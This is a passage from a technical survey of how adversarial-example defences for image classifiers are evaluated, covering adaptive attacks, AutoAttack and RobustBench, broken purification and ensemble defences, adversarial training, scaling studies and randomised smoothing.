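Under the guidelines, defenders should assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack. No defender can do that much work, and a critic can always ask for one more attack. A reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues predicted that the arms race would continue, since inventors of defences might neglect strong attacks, deliberately or not. The reviewer asked for a few automatic strategies that everyone could apply, but Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

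Athalye and colleagues had proposed a practical stopping rule for evaluations. The defender finishes the defence and then attacks it, much as researchers measure accuracy on test data only after training. If the defender repairs the defence in response, the repaired version needs a new attack. Researchers can use this rule to decide when an evaluation is ready to publish, but not to judge whether the attack was good enough.

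Carlini and colleagues also wanted researchers other than a defence's inventor to re-examine it, even if the inventor had followed all their advice. They estimated that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one retested existing ones.

A proof that a defence is robust would remove the need to search for attacks, but in 2019 the best unproven defences had far higher estimated robustness than researchers could certify for any defence. Such proofs also usually cover only a particular set of images, so they don't guarantee robustness on new ones.

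In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) tested the attacks used to evaluate defences. They compared a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by finding a mistake in it, without showing that the theorem is false, but critics of a defence had usually been expected to produce adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted a way to show that an evaluation was inadequate without first breaking the defence.

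Their method plants adversarial examples where the attack should find them. For each test image, it works as follows.

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and other points exactly at its edge.
2. Keep all of the defended network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to give the inner points one label and the edge points another. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
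3. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Every edge point is an adversarial example for it, so a sound attack should succeed.
4. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries. If these succeed just as often, the planted examples were too easy to find and the test shows little.

In the linear example with a budget of 2, the edge point might be (1.4, −0.2), exactly 2 away from (3, 1). The new classifier's boundary could cross the line joining the two points at right angles, 1.5 from (3, 1). If an attack on the new classifier finds no adversarial example within 2, it has missed one that exists, whether or not the original classifier was robust.

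Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the detector does not flag the planted examples, and the attack has to find an example that also goes unflagged. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version if the detector seldom flags anything. In the second version, the detector does flag the planted examples, and the attack has to find an input that gets flagged. Only an attack that accounts for the detector should pass both.

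Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, a set that only partly overlaps with the one retested in 2020. The original attacks failed the test for eleven of them, while stronger attacks that broke these defences passed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven. For the remaining two of the eleven, the test gave the first sign of a problem. They then found serious flaws in both evaluations and broke both defences with stronger attacks.

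The guidelines had already suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. The planted examples are more informative because the broken model keeps almost all of the defence, including whatever might be obstructing the attack. Other checks, such as Pintor and others' failure indicators, monitor a running attack for signs such as vanishing gradients. The planted examples also work for attacks that use no gradients.

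An attack that fails the test is too weak to support the defender's claim, though the defence may still be sound. Passing is weaker evidence, because the real adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. The new last layer also changes the problem the attack has to solve, so an attack might do well on the two-label version and still struggle with the original classifier.

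## 2020 to 2026: standard attack suites and the defences they misjudge

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and thought it was often unclear which proposed defences worked. Each team chose its own attacks and settings, so two defences with the same reported robust accuracy might have been tested very differently. Earlier attempts at a common test had not solved this. The website RobustML relied on outsiders to submit attacks, and too few did. DEEPSEC, a platform that ran many attacks on many defences, averaged the results across attacks, although an attacker needs only the most effective one.

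In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that evaluations could be wrong even when researchers tried to follow the 2019 guidelines. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a test that worked without retuning for each new defence, and built one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if none of them makes the model misclassify it.

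### Auto-PGD and its two losses

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD. The success of ordinary PGD depends heavily on its step size, which the tester has to choose. Ordinary PGD also doesn't adjust to how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss usually levelled off after a few steps.

Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice epsilon, long enough to carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

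- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step size there.

After halving its step length, the attack returns to the best point found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, each of the first 22 steps is 16 levels long. If only 15 of them raise the loss, the next steps are 8 levels long. A run of 1,000 steps explores for 220 steps before the first checkpoint, so allowing more steps makes the search wider as well as longer.

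Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the ordinary training loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks.

The training loss has a weakness of its own, which defensive distillation had exposed: its gradient vanishes when the logits are very large. The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids this but still grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt it too. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

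DLR(x, y) = − (logit of y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The photograph with logits of 4.1 for cat, 3.9 for dog and 0.5 for horse has a DLR loss of −0.2/3.6, or about −0.056. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −20/360, the same value. The loss is positive only if the predicted label is wrong. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with the training loss, then once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, using a targeted version of the DLR loss.

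### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, the third attack, is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary as flat near the current point and projects the point onto it, but it keeps pulling the search back towards the original image. AutoAttack's version uses the boundary with one target class at a time, because computing gradients for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at every step would take too much time and memory.

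Square Attack uses the network's scores but not its gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking stops the other three attacks. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if it brings the network closer to a mistake, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image.

### Fifty models retested

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, mostly from papers at leading conferences. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

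The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of about 8/255: Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, a k-WTA network, a network by Wang and Zhang, and a network by Pang and others.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, training loss | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
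| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Pang and others | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-WTA | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On Pang's network, the choice of loss changed the result by 89 points. FAB found no adversarial examples on the k-WTA network, so accuracy stayed the same as on unaltered images. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable of the four attacks and never did more than 12 points worse than the best of them.

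Nine randomised models also scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients at each step when attacking the randomised models, as in EOT. Croce and Hein left out FAB because it stops so close to the boundary that a small random variation can restore the correct label.

### RobustBench

Croce, Hein and others built a public leaderboard, RobustBench, around AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of robustness, but criticises it for lacking ordinary networks for comparison. RobustBench fixes the perturbation budgets at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. Anyone submitting a defence must supply a public paper and the trained model, and the maintainers rerun the evaluation.

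The leaderboard excludes three kinds of classifier:

- *Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero*, for example because they round their inputs. Testers can attack these with BPDA, but the right stand-in differs from one defence to the next.
- *Classifiers with random components.* EOT often works on them but not always, and an image may get different labels on different runs, which changes the meaning of robust accuracy.
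- *Classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input.* Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

The excluded kinds of defence match the shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the exclusions might bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable figures for fewer defences to inflated figures for all of them. They promised to lift the restrictions if someone found a standard test that worked for the excluded kinds.

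AutoAttack can overestimate a classifier's robustness even when the classifier satisfies the rules. On the k-WTA network, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign of gradient masking. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced the accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack had lowered accuracy even further on a similar network. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest accuracy found with any attack.

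### Defences that change with each input

Researchers continued to propose defences of the excluded kinds, and often tested them with AutoAttack. One group of these defences uses optimisation to adjust the input or the network for each image it classifies. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined a range of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and found that none significantly improved on the underlying fixed network. Some weakened it, and all required more computation per image.

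SODEF, for example, adds a differential equation to an already robust network, designed to pull slightly disturbed inputs back to a stable state. Its inventors computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing every step. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, ran AutoAttack with these gradients and measured 57.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 53.7% for the network without SODEF. When they ran AutoAttack with gradients computed directly through the defence, accuracy was 49.3%, which is 4.4 points lower than without SODEF.

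### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classifying them. Their defence, DiffPure, first mixes the input x with random noise:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the attacker's changes, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. With a lower α, the noise hides more of the attack but also more of the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise makes the distribution of adversarial images more like that of clean ones. Their proof doesn't rule out the model turning some individual images into pictures of the wrong class.

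Ordinary gradient computation requires storing every denoising step, which takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues also used the adjoint method. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was up to 5.4 points higher than that of the best adversarially trained networks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives DiffPure's original score as 70.6%.

Lee and Kim doubted the gradients, since the adjoint method is exact in theory but relies on a numerical solver. They replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and computed gradients directly through that. They also tried PGD with 200 steps, averaging 20 gradients at each. These are their results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

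| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | stand-in for the whole purification | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT | adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | shortened process | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT | shortened process | 46.8% |

Better gradients account for a difference of almost 28 points, and using PGD instead of AutoAttack accounts for almost 17. Auto-PGD's step-size rule may partly explain the gap between PGD and AutoAttack. The loss on a randomised defence goes up and down by chance, which can make the attack shorten its steps too early. GDMP, another diffusion defence, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%.

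The shortened process only approximates the real one, but *ADBM* (2024) reached about the same figure for DiffPure, 46%, using full gradients. To save memory, it stored a few intermediate results and recomputed the rest.

Two later papers object that most evaluations purify each adversarial image only once, although an attacker who fails can submit the same image again. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing once understates this risk. It also argues that averaging gradients over all possible purifications weakens an attack, so its own attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) also allows resubmission and reports that purification then collapses. Whether repeated attempts should count depends on the threat model, since they matter less where a service limits them. Some of the successes would also be chance errors.

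Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which a denoiser has difficulty removing. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of two standard purification defences to 0% on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the picture looks instead of using a norm budget, so the result does not refute a claim of robustness to changes of up to 8/255. *TARO* also reports that its own purifier is much more robust, but the only evidence so far comes from its inventors' tests.

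### An ensemble that looked interpretable

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that needed neither adversarial training nor purification. They gave a network several copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They had noticed that when an attack changes a network's output from "dog" to "car", the earlier layers often still respond to a dog. They therefore trained a classifier on each of several layers and combined their outputs with a rule called CrossMax, which stops one overconfident layer from deciding the result.

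Suppose that an attack has fooled only the third of three layers:

| | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 12 | 1 |

The averages are 3.7 for cat and 6 for dog, so an ordinary ensemble predicts "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each row's largest value from every entry in that row, then does the same to each column of the result. In this example it then takes the middle value in each column, which gives 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for horse, so it predicts "cat".

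Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. With some adversarial training, accuracy rose to 78% and 51%, ahead of the best published results. They also reported, as further evidence of robustness, that attacks on their network produced changes people could recognise as features of the target class. They hypothesised that a model with this property will also be robust.

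Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 images from each data set. They plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. Holding the defence's random choices constant made the loss much smoother, but CrossMax also hid useful gradients. They therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average while running their PGD attack, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. Each row of the table adds one improvement to the attack.

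| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … with CrossMax replaced during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| … with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second attack, based on Auto-PGD, reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. The adversarially trained versions were not public, so the retest does not cover the 78% and 51% claims. But it refutes the hypothesis about recognisable changes, as ME-Net had. Robust networks often have interpretable gradients, but a network can have them without being robust.

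The attackers' first report also contained a serious mistake. They ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's result instead of from the original image, which allowed changes up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images to disk and checked them with a separate program that contained no attack code.

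### A misplaced approximation in Sabre

Sabre, the repeatedly repaired defence mentioned earlier, filters each image before an adversarially trained network labels it. Its inventors reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

The filter had usable gradients, but the test code wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced them with a much worse approximation. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. Dhillon and Carlini had warned in 2020 that BPDA weakens many attacks, and this was an extreme case.

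The inventors then changed the code three times:

- One version rounded pixel values with a supposedly differentiable function whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Here BPDA was the right tool, and putting it in raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 100%.
- The next version rounded inside the filter, which made the gradient zero. Carlini switched off the rounding during the search and on again for the final test, and accuracy was 0%.
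- The last version had no rounding, but PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Sabre's published results already showed signs that its evaluation was flawed. It kept about 93% accuracy with an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture grey, and it did better on speech commands under attack than without one. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and images of the paper, GPT-4's output identified both problems.

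Sabre's inventors had also described it as robust to adaptive attacks. They told Carlini they meant that AutoAttack had succeeded no more often than PGD. AutoAttack is not adaptive, because it uses the same settings for every defence, and AutoAttack's inventors describe it and adaptive attacks as complementary.

### Dummy classes

A recent defence exploits AutoAttack's definition of success. For a problem with K classes, its network produces 2K logits, one for each real class and one for a matching dummy class. For example, training steers adversarial images of cats towards "dummy cat", which the defence then reports as "cat".

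Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat produces logits of 3 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. The cat logit is no longer the largest, so AutoAttack counts this as a success and stops working on the image, but the final answer is still "cat". The attack really succeeds only if another class has a higher logit than both cat and dummy cat.

In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduced a loss that pushes down the logits of both the true class and its dummy class, with weights that shift during the search. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence to 29.5%, compared with 58.6% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's overestimate came as much from which outputs it was run on as from the attacks themselves. A tester could have run it on the defence's final predictions by merging each pair of logits into one, taking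 the larger. But someone has to notice that the merge is needed, and a fixed suite leaves out that step of an adaptive attack.

### Checking the attack

Testers can look for such failures before they know how to break a defence. Zimmermann and colleagues plant adversarial examples and require an attack to find at least 95% of them. In one published evaluation they describe, the attack found 4%. When Zhang and colleagues applied this test to the 2024 ensemble, the original evaluation scored 60%.

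Zimmermann and colleagues found that some inadequate evaluations passed the test, and that some attacks failed it but still broke the defence they were aimed at.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per network, using small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar loss curves, and their gradients changed direction by similar amounts from step to step. The number of steps before the label changed distinguished these networks better. A smoothly rising loss is therefore weak evidence of how robust a network is, at least at this scale.

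### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues object to AutoAttack even where it works as intended, because it tests a single perturbation budget, does not show how much more a better attack might find, and cannot be adjusted to the computing time available. They replace it with a selection from a large pool of minimum-norm attacks.

The attack frontier, as they call it, is the smallest change that any attack in the pool finds for each image, and they score each attack by how close it comes to this frontier. Suppose the pool contains only attacks A and B. For three images, A finds changes of length 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0, and B finds 1.5, 1.4 and 4.0, so the frontier is 1.0, 1.4 and 4.0. An attack that found nothing shorter than 4.0 for any image would score 0, and one that matched the frontier would score 1. Compared with three changes of 4.0, the frontier's changes are shorter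 by a total of 5.6, A's by 5.0 and B's by 5.1, so A scores 5.0/5.6 = 0.89 and B scores 5.1/5.6 = 0.91. Running both and keeping the shorter change for each image scores 1, because A does better on the first image and B on the second.

A greedy procedure then sets the number of queries for each attack. It starts with none and repeatedly adds queries where they raise the average score most per query. Some attacks end up with only 100 or 200 queries because their results rarely improve after that.

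An L2 ensemble with 4,000 queries per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences not used in the selection, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. The L-infinity ensembles did so on up to ten. The full curves also showed how much RobustBench's rankings depend on its chosen perturbation budgets. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

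However, the frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool. These attacks follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could defeat all of them. An ensemble could then score close to 1 while missing adversarial examples much nearer to the image.

### What a suite score is worth

A common test makes results comparable. Anyone can run AutoAttack without knowing how a defence works, while a tailored attack takes an expert's time. Used as a minimum standard, AutoAttack would have corrected almost every overestimate in Croce and Hein's sample before publication. It also showed that several defences with record claims were weaker than Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017. RobustBench helped people who design attacks by letting them compare attacks on more than 80 networks. Before that, they had mostly used the same two or three well-known networks, where the best attacks differed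 by a few hundredths of a point.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues had gone further in 2019, calling evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". That is too harsh for adversarially trained networks with ordinary gradients, where AutoAttack and attacks that use more computation usually give robust accuracies within a fraction of a percentage point of each other. It is much more accurate for the defences that RobustBench excludes. A popular suite also influences which defences people build, because a design that happens to defeat it looks like progress and gets published.

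In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), Habibi, Ziu and colleagues make a similar claim for a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states. Without adversarial training, the network kept 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's version for randomised defences. They compare this with 71.3% for DiffPure under the same protocol, although PGD with better gradients had already reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 47%. They also ran Square Attack, transfer attacks and PGD with up to 100 steps, averaging five gradients per step. The attack that broke the 2024 ensemble averaged up to 100 gradients per step and still had to replace CrossMax to bring accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 50%.

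## 2017 to 2026: defences that move the boundary

Most defences that adaptive attacks broke had left the decision boundary close to the data and only made it harder to find. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images, and certification proves that no boundary lies within a stated distance of an input. Claims based on these two methods have mostly held. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255, and AutoAttack later lowered the figure by less than two percentage points.

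### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst allowed version of each image:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ epsilon of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD from a random starting point, then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

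Under Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the true worst case gives the right direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The loss of these networks is not exactly smooth, and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training can fail if the attack used in training is weak. FGSM tries only one point, which differs from the original image by epsilon in every value, so a network can learn to label that point correctly and still mislabel points between it and the original. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images. The same failure occurs with other norms. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) trained three CIFAR-10 networks with a one-step attack that could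 change 20 pixels, and a stronger attack of the same kind reduced their accuracy to between 0.0% and 0.8%. With a smoother loss, one-step training gave 59% to 79% accuracy. One-step training can also work under the L-infinity norm. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, note that Wong and others roughly matched PGD training with a form of FGSM.

The network also has to be large enough for adversarial training. Under L-infinity, the boundary has to separate whole boxes around the images, not just the images themselves, so it needs to be more complicated than in ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size learned well from ordinary images.

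### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of unaltered inputs the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lies within epsilon of the boundary. Mądry and colleagues' network mislabels 12.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 56.0% under AutoAttack, so its boundary error is at least 43.3%.

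Reducing one part can increase the other. Suppose the inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width epsilon that alternate between classes A and B. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no ordinary error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within epsilon of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always answers "A" has an ordinary error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because it has no boundary.

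Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

L(f(x), y) + β · maximum over x′ within epsilon of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term compares the output for the unaltered image with the correct label. The second compares that output with the most different output for any nearby image, which pushes the boundary away. The second term needs no label, so it can also use unlabelled images.

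In TRADES, the weight β sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. On a small CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under PGD by only 6.0. A larger network trained with β at 6 had 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. Its ordinary accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 87.3% for theirs.

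*Auto-ART* (2026) cites later work by Li and others that found gradient masking in TRADES under certain settings, so a TRADES network still needs testing with attacks that don't rely on its gradients.

### From 44% to 75%

Most of the later progress came from larger networks and far more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers added synthetic ones from image generators. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images. Their largest training run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because attacking every batch with ten steps of PGD multiplies the computation in each training step by about nine.

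| CIFAR-10 network, budget 8/255 | Synthetic training images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | 87.3% | 44.0% |
| Zekai Wang and others, 2023 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| The same network with MeanSparse, 2024 | 300 million | 93.6% | 75.3% |

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still listed the last of these as the most robust of 98 networks in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 category, none published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' original network first. Habibi and colleagues report 76.6% for their oscillator network, but they used a different protocol, so the figure isn't directly comparable.

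The last 1.6 points in the table are the least certain. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) take a trained network and replace each internal value close to its average with that average. They argue that these small deviations from the average matter little for ordinary images but that attackers can exploit them. The replacement also makes the gradient zero wherever it applies, and they acknowledge that it masks gradients.

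They therefore ran two further tests on a much smaller network. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, MeanSparse raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. Under their adaptive attack, which penalised changes that MeanSparse would erase, accuracy was 53.6% with MeanSparse and 51.6% without it. Both results suggest a real but small gain. An attack that used BPDA to ignore the replacement in the backward pass would test MeanSparse more directly, particularly on the record network.

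### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.

The next table compares Amini and colleagues' results with the best ordinary accuracy that *VanillaBench* found for each data set. Some of the difference comes from better model designs rather than from accuracy lost by making models robust.

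| Data set and budget | Robust accuracy with MeanSparse | Its ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.9% | 91.0% |

More data and larger networks have reduced both ordinary error and boundary error. Between 2017 and 2024, ordinary error on CIFAR-10 fell from 12.7% to 6.3%, and boundary error measured with AutoAttack fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. The trade-off remains for a given network and data set, where a higher β increases robustness but lowers accuracy.

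### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on data sets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the results with formulas such as

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. In the main formula, B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The fit showed that earlier teams had used networks too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of the previous best, trained with the same amount of computation, did about a point better.

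The formulas also predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

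Some of the remaining errors may come from invalid test images rather than from a weakness in the network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 test images that the best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the altered image no longer clearly showed its original class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Poor picture quality alone does not explain this, since people were on average 25 percentage points more accurate on the unaltered versions.

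On CIFAR-10, changes within the 8/255 budget sometimes alter an image's true class. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The three colleagues' average of about 90% does not measure human robustness, because the sample is small and the attack targeted the network rather than them.

### Outside the trained norm

Adversarial training protects best against the changes it practised on. Garaev and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, one trained under the L2 norm and one under L-infinity:

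| Attack | Largest L2 length | Trained under L2 | Trained under L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% | 87% |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 66% |
| L-infinity, 0.025 | 1.39 | 54% | 68% |
| L-infinity, 0.25 | 13.9 | 6% | 5% |

Each network did better than the other in its own norm, at least at the smaller budgets. Garaev and colleagues conclude that L-infinity attacks are more dangerous than L2 attacks, but their budgets aren't directly comparable, because an L-infinity change of 0.025 can have almost three times the L2 length that the L2 attack allowed. The L-infinity attacks also ran for only five steps, so the true accuracies may be lower.

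The gap is larger for attacks that change only a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested robust CIFAR-10 networks against attacks that could change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels. One network trained against L-infinity attacks fell below 10% accuracy. It had been trained on small changes to every pixel, and turning a single pixel from black to white far exceeds that limit.

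### Randomised smoothing

A certificate replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof that none exists within some distance of an input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives one from a vote much like region classification. Its smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy with a base classifier f, and returns the most common label. Lecuyer and others had already proved a guarantee for such a vote, and Li and others had proved a stronger one, but Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone.

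Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g keeps its label under every L2 change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. If all that is known is that p_A is at least some value, p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A of at least 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 · 2.326, or about 1.16.

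Suppose exactly 1% of the noisy copies around x get a wrong label, and an attacker moves the image by δ. The wrongly labelled points could lie anywhere, so the proof has to hold for the arrangement that helps the attacker most. Moving the image makes points farther along δ more likely to be sampled as noisy copies, and points in the opposite direction less likely. In the worst arrangement, therefore, all the wrong labels lie beyond a flat surface perpendicular to δ.

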